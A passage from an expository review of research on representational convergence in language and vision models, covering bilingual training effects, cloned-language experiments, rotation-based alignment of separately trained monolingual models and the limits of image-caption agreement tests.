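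The tests for sharing also don't measure what the shared representation contains. A feature for breakfast that is equally active in five languages gets the maximum entropy, whether the model places breakfast near bread or near rice. Inserting "mill" into a French translation shows that the concept carries over, but not what else the model associates with mills. The averaging across languages in the EuroLLM study filters out some differences. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and inserting the average representation shifted the model's answer from "avocado" to "attorney". Most of the other languages have separate words for the two, so the average kept only the shared meaning.

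A shared space could spread one culture's associations to other languages. Suppose a model's training text is 90% English, in which weddings are white, and 10% Chinese, in which they are red. If the model keeps the two languages apart, "wedding" has a PMI of 2.30 with white in English, and the Chinese word for it has a PMI of 2.30 with red. If the model merges them completely, both words have the PMI values of the combined text, 2.21 with white and 0.64 with red. The model would then associate Chinese weddings with white by default. More complete sharing would make this model less accurate about Chinese weddings, even though the model would score higher on any test for a shared space.

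### Forty matched models

Merging would also pull the English concept a little towards the Chinese one. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) looked for such shifts by testing whether a second training language changes how a model represents English concepts. They trained 40 models of 310 million parameters each, with the same architecture, tokenizer and training recipe. The bilingual models were trained on alternating, equal blocks of English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. Mukherjee and colleagues compared them with models trained only on English. The text came from BabyBabelLM, which collects simple material such as conversations with children, children's books and subtitles.

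They tested 1,000 English concepts, covering subjects such as food, religion, family and law, against 50 contrasts such as rice and bread, sacred and secular, or white and red. For each contrast, they took the unit vector $u$ that points from one end to the other and measured how far along it each concept lies. The disagreement between models A and B is the average difference in position over the set of concepts $C$:

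$$D = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{w \in C}\left|\langle x^A_w, u^A\rangle - \langle x^B_w, u^B\rangle\right|$$

Two English-only models with different random seeds also disagree, so Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted the average disagreement between such models. The second language might explain the disagreement that remains.

A bilingual model must either see half as much English as an English-only model or train for twice as long. Mukherjee and colleagues tried both options, with shared and with separate English documents. The last two columns of the table compare the median excess with the disagreement between English-only models.

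| What the two models have in common | English documents | Median excess | Disagreement between English-only models | Excess as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English (1,500 steps each) | shared | 0.16 | 2.26 | 7% |
| Amount of English (1,500 steps each) | separate | 0.18 | 2.26 | 8% |
| Total training (3,000 steps each) | shared | 0.53 | 3.20 | 17% |
| Total training (3,000 steps each) | separate | 0.32 | 3.20 | 10% |

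They report a positive excess in all 32 comparisons, one for each language in each row. Using separate documents did not consistently raise or lower the excess. It was already there at the first checkpoint, after 500 steps, and was largest in the middle layers on average.

Before each comparison, they aligned the two models with a Procrustes rotation fitted on 3,000 common English words. This step can't affect $D$, because a rotation turns a model's concepts and contrasts together and leaves every inner product the same. The mean excess with shared documents was therefore 0.386 whether they fitted the rotation to the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) or to the contextual states (the vectors that come out of the layers). The measure is sound because it compares relations within each model, but its stability when they changed the alignment words is automatic and adds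 no support. An affine map, which can also stretch the space, changed the result to 0.580.

As a share of the ordinary disagreement between English-only models, the excess is about 14% for contextual states and 11% for token embeddings. Mukherjee and colleagues stress that the absolute excess is far larger in the contextual states, at 0.386 compared with 0.014, but $D$ depends on the scale of the vectors, and English-only models also disagree far more in their contextual states.

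### How firm the excess is

The estimate of ordinary disagreement comes from only three pairs of English-only models. Its standard deviation was 0.18 for the shorter training runs and 0.30 for the longer ones, so the excesses of 0.16 and 0.18 in the first two rows are no larger than the typical spread between seeds. The intervals for some languages are wide. Each bilingual condition had just one seed, so nobody knows how much the Chinese result, for instance, would change in a second run.

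The agreement among the eight languages is weaker evidence than it looks, because the eight bilingual models in the same row appear to share an English-only reference. Their results may therefore not be independent, as with the societies in Galton's problem. If the reference happened to be unusual, all eight results would be too high.

The controls also never match the amount of English and total training at the same time. A bilingual model that has seen as much English as an English-only model has trained for twice as long, and one that has trained for the same time has seen half as much English. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that neither difference alone can explain the excess, because it persists when they remove either one. But each comparison still includes one of the differences, and either could produce an excess. Longer training clearly matters, since the disagreement between English-only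 models rose from 2.26 to 3.20 when training doubled. Comparing an English-only model at 1,500 steps with another at 3,000 would show how much of the excess appears without a second language.

The meaning of individual movements is also unclear. Mukherjee and colleagues show twelve cases in which a concept moved towards one end of a contrast with some added languages and towards the other end with others. These reversals could occur because each language brings its own associations, but they could also come from random variation between runs, which is much larger than the average excess. The study doesn't test whether the movements match the customs of people who speak the added languages.

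A second measure shows how unstable relations between concepts are in models this small. Between two English-only models, 77% of a concept's 25 nearest neighbours differed, and adding a second language raised this only to 79%. The neighbours of "vegan" and "bamboo" differed almost completely. Those of phrases such as "extended mother" and "sacred prayer" differed least, probably because other items on the list, such as "extended father" and "sacred curse", contain the same words.

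### Would any second corpus do the same?

If the added languages bring in cultural associations, concepts with little cultural content should move less. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with 100 common physical terms, such as body parts. These moved more than the main concepts, with a mean excess of 0.483 compared with 0.386. The researchers therefore describe the result as a general change in representation, not a specifically cultural one.

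The control is imperfect because physical terms can also move for a partly cultural reason. If Chinese text changed the model's representation of "red", it would also shift the contrast between white and red, and every word measured against that contrast, including "knee", could appear to move. Still, the result doesn't support the cultural explanation, since the cultural concepts did not move more than the others.

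Several other things could shift English concepts. The mixture of conversations, books and subtitles varies between languages in BabyBabelLM, so the second half of the training text differs in genre as well as culture. Some written words also have unrelated meanings in two languages. The French word "pain" means bread, and a model with one tokenizer for French and English may use the same token for it and the English word "pain". Fitting a second language into a network of the same size could also be enough to change how the model represents English. Mukherjee and colleagues mention competition for parameters as a possible mechanism and leave the question open.

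A second language with exactly the same content as English would make it easier to measure the effect of the second corpus itself.

### Cloned languages

A cloned language is a copy of a real language in which every token has a new symbol. K and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 with "Fake-English", which they made by shifting every character's code by a large constant. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) instead used a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens and added 2,048 to each token's number. If "dog" were token 17, its copy would be token 2,065. The copy has the same grammar, topics and culture as the original but shares none of its tokens, so the model receives it as a separate language.

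Mukherjee and colleagues didn't train a model on English and a clone of English, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the added languages' content from the effect of adding any language at all. If a clone produced an excess of 0.15 where the real languages produced 0.16, nearly all of the effect would come from having a second set of tokens. If it produced none, the cause would be some difference between English and the other languages, which could be grammar or genre as well as culture. Training on text machine-translated from English would help narrow down the cause, because such text has the vocabulary and grammar of another language but the topics of English writers.

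Existing clone experiments suggest that the excess for a clone would not be zero. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024), Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on English books and clones of English. They measured perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better.

| Training text | Perplexity on English | Perplexity on the clone |
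|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion tokens of English | 21.9 | – |
| 0.6 billion tokens of English | 25.3 | – |
| 0.6 billion of English and 0.6 billion of the clone | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| 1.08 billion of English and 0.12 billion of the clone | 22.5 | 32.8 |

The second and third rows repeat Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison with equal amounts of English, but the added language is a clone. The model's English became slightly worse even though the clone contained no new culture, grammar or genre. Schäfer and colleagues didn't measure contrasts between concepts, so we don't know how much those shifted. But adding a second corpus with the same culture clearly can disturb what a model learns about English.

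The model trained on equal parts English and clone also failed to link the two languages, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02 between a token and its copy. With 90% English and 10% clone, the similarity rose to 0.28. The rarer language benefited too, with a perplexity of 32.8 in the mixed model, compared with 48.4 in a model trained on 0.12 billion tokens of that language alone. Schäfer and colleagues could not establish whether imbalance had the same effect with real languages.

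This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the architecture alone produces a shared space. No two languages have more in common than English and its clone, yet the model represented them separately when it saw equal amounts of each. Two differences may have made sharing more likely for the French, German, Arabic and Chinese in Harrasse and colleagues' balanced mix. Those languages share some written tokens, while a clone is designed to share none with the original, and four languages put more pressure on a model's capacity than two. Schäfer and colleagues found signs of such pressure when they trained a model on ten clones in equal parts. It did as well on each clone as a model trained on a single language with about 1.7 times as much text as that clone had.

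Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested whether facts pass from one language to another. They created 2,048 invented facts, such as one about a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and inserted each into the training text a controlled number of times in each language. With $N_A$ and $N_B$ for the number of times a fact appeared in languages A and B, they fitted the model's accuracy on questions in language A:

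$$\mathrm{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ measures how much reading a fact in language B helps the model compared with reading it in A. For English and its clone, the ratio was about zero at both 360 million and 7 billion parameters. It was still about zero when the model read the same corpus in both versions. With real languages, the ratio at 360 million parameters was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian.

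Shared tokens made a large difference. When Gaber and colleagues tied half of each token's vector to that of its copy, the value of a fact in the other language rose to 83%. It rose to 79% when each pair had identical vectors only at the start of training, though the vectors then diverged during training. *PreAlign* (2024) also used this approach with a clone of English. For English and Arabic, replacing Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary raised the value from 0.9% to as much as 12.6%.

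These results cast doubt on a cultural interpretation of the 40-model experiment. Its models were about as large as Gaber and colleagues' smaller ones and were also trained on equal amounts of both languages. If facts hardly pass between languages in such models, Chinese text about red weddings should have little effect on the English word "wedding", and interference is the more likely cause of the shifts. But an association that appears in thousands of documents may spread more easily than an isolated fact, and the value of a fact in the other language rose to 5.9% in a bilingual model with 7 billion parameters.

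Gaber and colleagues also compared the set of English embeddings with the set of clone embeddings. Tokens were not close to their copies, but the two sets had a similar structure, and a linear map could largely align them. The network had learned much the same arrangement twice, in different parts of its space, because both halves of its training text had the same statistics. Two languages can therefore have similar structures without sharing a space, so a shared space is not the right place to look for universal structures. A better test is to compare models that share no parameters and learned from different people's writing.

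## Models trained separately in different languages

Researchers made such comparisons long before large language models existed. Early methods gave each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appeared in. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that these vectors formed similar patterns in different languages. They used a bilingual dictionary to fit a linear map from one language's vectors to another's, and the map also worked for words outside the dictionary. Later researchers got better results by restricting the map to rotations and reflections. Some fitted the map with a dictionary containing only numerals, and others did so without a dictionary.

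The patterns did not always match well. In 2018 Anders Søgaard and colleagues questioned whether word vectors in different languages had the same shape. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (Wu, Conneau and colleagues, 2019) reports that other studies found a poorer match for distantly related languages and for text from different domains. Shared content could explain why domain matters. The finding about distant languages is harder to interpret because they differ in grammar as well as in culture.

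Wu and colleagues trained separate BERT models on the English, French, German, Russian and Chinese editions of Wikipedia. They could often match sentences to their translations after fitting a rotation between two models' representations on 10,000 other translated pairs. The separate models' representations were only slightly less similar, as measured by CKA, than those of models trained on two languages together, and encoders with random weights scored lower than both. But all five models had learned from Wikipedia, whose editions cover many of the same subjects. In jointly trained models, replacing Wikipedia with general web text for one language lowered average scores by 1.4 to 6.2 points depending on the task, but Wu and colleagues did not run this test on separately trained models.

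Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, trained a BERT model on English, froze its layers and learned new token vectors for a second language. The best version averaged 70.0% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, against 71.1% for models trained on both languages at once. Layers trained only on English were evidently usable for other languages. But the new token vectors were trained to suit those layers, so the result is evidence of compatibility, as with Lenc and Vedaldi's joined vision networks, and doesn't show what a separate model of the second language would have learned.

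### Nine languages and 36 pairs

The most thorough test so far is *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, August 2026), which compared separate models of English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, French, Russian, German and Japanese. The models came from *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024), which trained over 1,000 small models, each on text in one of 350 languages. The nine main models have 125 million parameters each and the same GPT-2-style architecture. Each was trained on the equivalent of 1,000 MB of English text, adjusted for how many bytes its language needs to express the same content. Each has its own tokenizer, and no two models share any parameters or token vectors.

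Zhou and colleagues gave both models in a pair the same sentences, each in its own language. They reduced each sentence to one vector by averaging the vectors $h_i$ of its $n$ tokens, giving more weight to later ones:

$$v = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,h_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} i}$$

These models process text from left to right, so only the later tokens' vectors can reflect most of the sentence. Zhou and colleagues also tried a plain average and compared single words with their translations. The table gives the mean last-layer CKA over all 36 pairs, using professionally translated sentences from FLORES-200.

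| What each vector stands for | Matched | Shuffled baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence, with later tokens weighted more | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A sentence, with all tokens weighted equally | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| A word, matched with its translation | 0.38 | 0.03 |

The matched score was higher than the shuffled one for every pair at every layer. Three other collections of translated sentences gave similar averages. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. English and French score 0.81 in one place and 0.86 in another, apparently on the same test, and the appendix values give a plain average of about 0.79 instead of 0.72. These discrepancies are small compared with the gap between matched and shuffled scores.

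Agreement was about half as high for single words as for sentences. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because CKA depends on the number and variety of items, and the program that matched words with their translations makes mistakes. But concepts such as "pet" and "mourning" are closer to words than to sentences, so the lower score may be more relevant to them.

Alignment grew steadily as the training text increased from 5 MB to 10, 100 and 1,000 MB. Zhou and colleagues point out that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts this. The rival explanation predicts it too, as in the wedding example. The models trained on 5 and 10 MB also have fewer layers and parameters than the others, so the increase in alignment may not be due to data alone.

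English also aligned with four languages that have much less text online. In the middle layer, its CKA was 0.84 with Tagalog, 0.82 with Swahili, 0.81 with Amharic and 0.80 with Northern Uzbek. The shuffled baseline was about 0.25 for each language except Amharic, where it was 0.41.

### Distance between languages

Alignment was weaker between languages whose grammars differed more. English and German scored 0.82, Chinese and Hindi 0.65, and Chinese and Arabic 0.64. Zhou and colleagues compared the scores with distances from URIEL, a database of language features, and found a rank correlation of −0.64 with syntactic distance. A correlation of −1 would mean that alignment fell with every increase in distance.

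| Measure for each pair of languages | Rank correlation with CKA |
|---|---|
| Syntactic distance | −0.64 |
| Geographic distance | −0.44 |
| How poorly the two models predict text | −0.43 |
| Distance in the language family tree | −0.37 |
| Difference in speech sounds | −0.12, not significant |

The rival explanation predicts a decline with distance, but culture need not be the cause. Differences in word order could also contribute, because the model uses last-layer vectors to predict the next word, which depends on word order. The measures are also correlated. English, French, German and Spanish have similar grammar and common ancestors, and their speakers live close to each other and have translated each other's books for centuries. Zhou and colleagues don't try to separate these influences. Galton's problem arises here too, because the 36 pairs come from only nine languages and each language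 appears in eight pairs. The reported significance levels are therefore probably too optimistic.

Chinese and Japanese could help separate the effects of grammar from those of contact. They belong to different families and have quite different word order, but Japanese writers borrowed from Chinese for well over a thousand years. With the plain average on FLORES, the Chinese model was more similar to the Japanese model (0.82) than to any other, which suggests a role for contact. But on Tatoeba, a collection of short sentences translated by volunteers, the same pair had the lowest score, 0.43. The Tatoeba scores are hard to compare because the sentences differ from pair to pair, and one pair of languages isn't enough to separate the two effects.

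### Five models from different developers

The Goldfish models share a design, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from different research groups. The average CKA across the ten pairs of models was 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled sentences.

| | Pythia (English) | Zh-Pythia (Chinese) | Tucano (Portuguese) | Bielik (Polish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
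| Zh-Pythia (Chinese) | 0.70 | | | |
| Tucano (Portuguese) | 0.84 | 0.69 | | |
| Bielik (Polish) | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.66 | |
| Minerva (Italian) | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The order does not simply follow the distance between languages. The English model is closer to the Chinese model than to the Polish one, and it is closer to the Portuguese model than the Italian model is. Differences in the models' design and training probably explain some of this.

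Zhou and colleagues describe all five as monolingual, but they checked the training text only for the Goldfish models, and two of the five may be mislabeled. Minerva's developers appear to have trained it on English as well as Italian, and Bielik, which has the same architecture as the multilingual Qwen2.5, may have started from that model's weights. Without these two, the three remaining pairs average 0.74, so the result would still hold, but on much less evidence.

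In a smaller test, Zhou and colleagues compared models trained on the same language by different developers. The English Goldfish model and Pythia-160M were similar in their first and last layers but less so in the middle. Chinese models showed the same pattern. Training on the same language therefore does not guarantee high similarity in every layer.

### A single rotation

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether a rotation could turn one model's sentence vectors into another's. For each pair of languages, they used about 4,000 translated sentences to fit the rotation and about 1,000 others to test it. They counted a translation as found if its vector was the closest to the rotated vector. They also tried two kinds of map that, unlike a rotation, can change distances and angles.

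| Map between the last layers | Translations found | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 |
| Rotation or reflection | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Any linear map, plus a shift | 81.4% | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.456 |

The rotation found the most translations even though the more flexible maps had smaller errors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that stretching the space reduces the error but distorts the angles that the search relies on. Middle layers did even better. With the training sentences added to the search as distractors, the best layer gave 98.7% for English to Russian and 92.2% for English to Arabic.

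This result is much harder to dismiss than a high CKA, which a few large activations can produce. The test sentences were not used in the fitting, so the two models' representations must already have been arranged similarly.

The similarity covers only part of each representation, though. Zhou and colleagues measured the error left after the rotation in layer 8 for English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, and found it was 79% to 93% as large as the target vectors. The search still worked because the target vectors vary mainly along about 43 to 67 of their 768 directions, and most of the error was in the other directions. The main directions are enough to pick out one travel tip from a thousand varied sentences, but which colours lie near "mourning" could depend on the others.

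### Moving a capital city between models

The last experiment tested whether one model could use another's vectors. The researchers gave the English model "The capital of France is" and recorded its vectors for "France". They gave the German model the same kind of sentence about another country, such as Japan, replaced its vectors for that country with the rotated vectors for "France", and checked whether Paris became a more probable answer. The 30 countries gave 30 × 29 = 870 such combinations.

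The rotated vectors made the inserted country's capital more probable in 66% to 85% of cases across the French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese receiving models. Vectors from the receiving model itself did so in 76% to 98% of cases, which is a reasonable ceiling. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English ones did so in about 50% of cases, and unrotated English vectors did so in fewer. The rotation was fitted on whole sentences and never adjusted for this task, so the transfer is good evidence that the models encode countries in compatible ways.

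Zhou and colleagues claim a bit more than this in their abstract, where they write that the inserted vector "flips the prediction". They counted any rise in the probability of the right capital as a success, even if the capital did not become the model's top answer. For each language, they also chose the starting layer for the insertion that gave the best results. With a fixed starting layer, the score for English to German was 79.7%, compared with 48.5% for random vectors and a ceiling of 97.6%. Rotated vectors also beat random ones on six other relations between English and German, including landmarks and their cities (60.7% against 38.9%) and works and their authors (47.0% against 17.4%). The results were less certain for the three relations with the fewest examples.

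Capital cities are a poor test of cultural differences. People decide which city is a capital, so a learner that knew only about the physical world would have no reason to link Paris to France in this way. But nearly everyone who writes about capitals, in any language, agrees on which cities they are, so the transfer would succeed whether the models had learned about the world or read the same facts in different encyclopaedias.

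### How monolingual the models are

Comparing a German model with an English one is much less informative if the German model also learned English, which is a serious possibility for models trained on web text. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language classifier on six supposedly English corpora. Less than 1% of the text was in other languages, but in the worst case that still came to about 406 million tokens. Some lines gave English words next to their translations.

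The English model RoBERTa was better at identifying parts of speech in languages with more leaked text in its training data, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7. The correlation was weaker for BERT and T5, perhaps because their tokenizers often replaced foreign characters with a placeholder. Blevins and Zettlemoyer concluded that no model trained at scale is truly monolingual, but they did not train a model on cleaned text to confirm that the leaked text caused the better performance.

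Zhou and colleagues checked 5,000 lines from the training text of each Goldfish model for English. In the eight languages other than English, at most 0.1% of the lines were English, which would be about 1 MB of a 1,000 MB corpus. Hindi had the highest share, at five lines, so the true share could be about 0.2% given sampling error. The check also labels whole lines, so it can miss English phrases within them.

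Even 2 MB of English would be far too little to explain the results. After training on 5 MB of English, Chang and colleagues' English model wrote, for example, "Goldfish are a few years of the most of the most", so a German model could hardly have learned English from less. RoBERTa's most common foreign language made up only 0.15% of its training corpora, but that came to some 240 MB because the corpora were around 160 times as large as the German model's. Contamination is a bigger concern for the Swahili model, because 1.54% of the lines in its training data were English, or about 15 MB.

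Zhou and colleagues are therefore right in their main conclusion that models don't need joint training to develop representations that a rotation can align. Researchers had often attributed such alignment to shared vocabulary, shared parameters or mixed training text, and the Goldfish models have none of these. The result also shows that models' representations can agree even when their training texts share no language and, apart from translations, no documents. Shared English text therefore can't be the whole explanation for the similarity between language models. But Zhou and colleagues also say that alignment can "emerge from the structure of language and the world it describes", which leaves out the people who wrote the text.

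### What shuffling leaves in

The shuffled baseline uses the same sentences as the matched comparison but pairs them at random. Similarity that comes from the architecture, the width of the vectors or the overall statistics of a corpus would therefore raise both the matched and shuffled scores. Using 0.17 as the threshold in Gröger and colleagues' calibration lowers the score of 0.78 to 0.73.

The remainder must come from what a sentence shares with its translation, and some of that has little to do with concepts. For example, long sentences usually have long translations, and numbers, names and question marks often carry over. Shuffling breaks these links too, so they contribute to the gap.

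Shared topics can also make the models agree. A German model may group sentences about airports because German writers often mention passports, luggage and gates together. A Hindi model may do the same because airports work much the same way everywhere, and because Hindi readers use translated travel guides and read about the same airlines. Shuffling would remove the agreement in either case. Swapping sentences only within a topic would be a stricter test, because it would show how much of the agreement goes beyond a shared topic.

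### Where the training text came from

Zhou and colleagues describe the training corpora as disjoint, but the text for different languages came largely from the same kinds of source. Chang and colleagues started with a collection that includes Wikipedia, filtered Common Crawl pages, the Leipzig Corpora Collection, Bible translations, Tatoeba, and text from No Language Left Behind, Meta's machine translation project. When a language had less than 1,000 MB of text, they added more from two other collections, one of which includes translated sentences gathered from the web by ParaCrawl and from Wikipedia by WikiMatrix.

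They removed repeated passages within each language, but this can't detect a passage that appears in English in one corpus and in Hindi in another. The language check doesn't detect translations either. A Hindi article translated from English passes as Hindi, even though someone writing in English chose its subject, facts and comparisons. Neither study measures how much of the training text was translated.

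Memorised test sentences don't seem to explain the results. Some test sentences may have been in the training text, since Tatoeba was a source for both and OPUS, another test collection, was a training source for languages that needed extra text. But Chang and colleagues kept FLORES out of the training data, and for 98% of the languages they checked, they found fewer than ten FLORES sentences in the corpus. Average CKA was still higher on FLORES (0.78) than on Tatoeba (0.75) or OPUS (0.73).

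The Goldfish models are therefore trained on different languages but still share much cultural content. Chang and colleagues warn that the corpora are not perfectly comparable, since some contain more news and others more books or social media. These differences probably lower the agreement between models, while translations and shared subjects raise it.

### Test sentences written in English

*The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (Goyal, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers built the first large version of FLORES, which FLORES-200 extends to more languages. All 3,001 sentences were originally in English, with about a third each from Wikinews, Wikijunior (non-fiction for children) and the travel guide Wikivoyage. The researchers looked for topics of general interest to readers of any native language, and professional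 translators then translated the sentences.

This is sensible for testing translation software, but it makes the sentences less suitable for finding cultural differences. A Chinese model receives a Chinese translation of what an English-language author chose to say. The test can't show what a Chinese author would have said about the same event, or whether one would have written about it. Choosing topics of wide interest also excludes many subjects that only some cultures write about.

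The high scores probably aren't due only to test sentences having been first written in English. BouQUET, another of the four test collections, consists largely of sentences first written in other languages, and average CKA on it was 0.76. But any set of translated sentences is limited to what both languages can express, and favours subjects that can be translated closely.

The bigger problem is how few of the sentences concern matters on which cultures differ. Goyal and colleagues classified them by topic:

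| Topic | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Travel | 1,529 |
| Politics | 341 |
| Science | 325 |
| Crime | 313 |
| Sports | 162 |
| Geography | 86 |
| Entertainment | 68 |
| Health | 67 |
| Disasters | 65 |
| Nature | 45 |

There is no category for family, religion, manners or mourning, although some travel sentences describe local food and customs.

A simple calculation shows how little such sentences would affect the average. Suppose the models agree perfectly on most sentences but have completely unrelated vectors for a share $p$ of them. CKA adds up agreement over pairs of sentences, and only a share $(1-p)^2$ of the pairs consist of two sentences on which the models agree. With enough sentences, the other pairs nearly cancel out. If both kinds of sentence vary equally,

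$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx (1-p)^2$$

If the models disagreed completely on 2% of the sentences, CKA would therefore fall only from 1 to 0.96, which is less than the difference between the paper's two values for English and French. The search for translations is similarly insensitive, since failing on that 2% would lower its score by only two percentage points.

Real cultural differences would be smaller still. Chinese and English models would both place a sentence about a bride near other sentences about weddings, and might differ only in whether "red" or "white" was closer to it. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the positions of particular words, as Mukherjee and colleagues did when they found shifts in bilingual models' English concepts. The closest test of the Goldfish models compared single words and found an average CKA of 0.38, but it covered whatever words occurred in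 the test sentences and did not report words about customs separately from other words.

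## Images, scientific measurements and brains

Even a model trained only on Hindi learned from text that people wrote. People also influence photographs, simulated molecules and telescope images, even though these come from instruments, which have no customs. They decide where to point the instruments and which results to keep. For every study of such data, it therefore helps to ask whether people selected what the models learned from and whether they selected what the researchers tested the models on.

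The test data matter because two models that agree closely on things people like to photograph, such as dogs, cars and churches, may not agree on things people ignore.

### Pictures and their captions

Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. They scored each pair of models by the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that the two models had in common. Language models that predicted text better had higher scores with the vision models, and better vision models had higher scores with the language models. Even the highest score was only 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten.

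OpenAI trained CLIP to match web images with their captions, and its representations were more similar to those of language models than other vision models' were. The similarity fell after further training on ImageNet's categories. Human descriptions can therefore make a vision model more like a language model. But captions can't fully explain the similarity, because the representations of DINOv2, which Meta trained without captions or labels, also resemble those of language models well above chance.

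Agreement also depends on how detailed the captions are. Huh and colleagues used Llama 3 to shorten long descriptions of photographs to several lengths, and agreement was lower for the shorter versions.

### Human choices in images

A photograph records light, but people choose what to photograph and which pictures to keep. Wikipedia's editors then choose which pictures illustrate an article. People photograph brides far more often than registrars, for example, so a vision model's training images have many of the same emphases as a language model's training text.

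Labels add more human choices to the data. ImageNet's developers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, searched the web for pictures of each category and paid people to check the results. About 120 of the 1,000 categories in the most widely used version are dog breeds. A network that learns these labels has to distinguish Norfolk terriers from Norwich terriers, which few learners would otherwise need to do.

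Training without labels doesn't remove these choices. Meta collected most of DINOv2's training images by searching a large pool of web pictures for ones that resembled ImageNet and other existing collections. LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, includes only images whose captions CLIP scored as a good match. In both cases, earlier decisions about what to label or describe influenced which pictures later models saw.

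The selection is also uneven across cultures. In a 2018 comment in Nature, James Zou and Londa Schiebinger reported that more than 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, and only 3% from China and India together. They described image classifiers that labelled an American bride in white "bride" and "wedding", but a North Indian bride "performance art" and "costume". Photographs therefore contain a close counterpart to the wedding mix. Comparing a vision model with a language model rules out shared sentences as the cause of agreement, but shared habits in what people photograph and write about could still cause it.

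### Colour in photographs and in text

Shared habits are a less likely explanation for Huh and colleagues' results on colour. They counted how often colours occurred together in photographs from CIFAR-10 and arranged the colours so that their similarity matched PMI, the statistic in their proof. They made a second arrangement from language models' vectors for colour words, roughly following a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues. Both arrangements looked much like CIELAB, a colour space designed to make the distance between two colours reflect how different they look to people.

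The photographs probably produced this arrangement because neighbouring points on a leaf or a wall differ slightly in shade, so similar greens often appear together. This would happen in almost any collection of photographs, whatever the photographers' interests. Since the image arrangement used no words, the result is good evidence that "orange" is close to "red" in text partly for reasons outside language.

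However, human eyes influenced all three arrangements. CIELAB describes human vision, writers use colour words for what they see, and camera makers chose red, green and blue filters to suit human eyes. A camera built for bees would need an ultraviolet filter, and its pictures might give a different arrangement. The study therefore supports a structure shared by people with normal colour vision, but doesn't show that any learner would find it. Colour is also an easy case, because three numbers can describe any colour the eye distinguishes, whereas a concept such as "pet" has no such short description.

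### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Sophia Koepke, Alexei Efros and colleagues repeated the caption test on DINOv2 and the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures as starting points but searched for their neighbours in a much larger pool of either a million captioned pictures from Wikipedia or 15 million from LAION.

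| Pictures to choose from | Share of ten nearest neighbours in common | Same nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Their examples show why agreement fell. With only 1,024 captions, the language model's closest matches for a lighthouse on the Dutch island of Schiermonnikoog included a Welsh beach and a Swiss mountain. Two models can agree on such matches because the set contains no closer ones. With a million captions, the closest matches included a beach and a map of the same island.

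For a photograph of the back of a 2004 Volvo S80, the language model eventually chose a caption for the same car seen from the front, while a vision model tends to choose a car in the same pose. Both choices are sensible, but the language model's depends on what the caption writer recorded, which was the make, the year and the town.

Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement between models of the same kind did not collapse in a large collection. Pairs such as OpenLLaMA's 3- and 13-billion-parameter versions, or DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. The comparison of DINOv2 with CLIP is more informative because the OpenLLaMA models are closely related.

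When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, the agreement between text and images stayed about the same as the collection grew. That is about 10 neighbours in a collection of 1,024 pictures, but 150,000 in one of 15 million. Agreement on so large a group shows little more than that both models put cars with cars.

*From Plato to Aristotle* attributes the drop at least partly to this change of scale, since ten neighbours are a finer test in a larger collection. Its experiments with captioned photographs support this explanation. Scores for 10 and 100 neighbours differed by no more than 4% when the two numbers were the same share of their respective collections.

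But a finer test detects existing differences that a coarser one misses. Agreement fell much faster between language and vision models than between models of the same kind. If the change of scale were the only cause, it should have fallen at the same rate for every kind of pair.

The text and image models' distances also differ by more than their units. *From Plato to Aristotle* tested whether one model's distances were a stretched version of the other's. After the best straight-line fit, allowing any increasing curve explained only about 0.1% more of the remaining difference. The two papers therefore agree on most of the facts: vision and language models share broad groupings but differ on close comparisons. Koepke and colleagues hold that full convergence would require agreement at every scale, and the present evidence falls well short of that standard.

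### Right category, different picture

An earlier version of *Back into Plato's Cave* includes a test that distinguishes poor representations from ones that merely differ between models. Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet pictures with captions written by Google's Gemini, which averaged almost 1,000 words. With 49 candidates in each category, DINOv2 found a neighbour in the right category 46.1% of the time and OpenLLaMA 58.0%, but the two models found the same item in only about 11% of cases.

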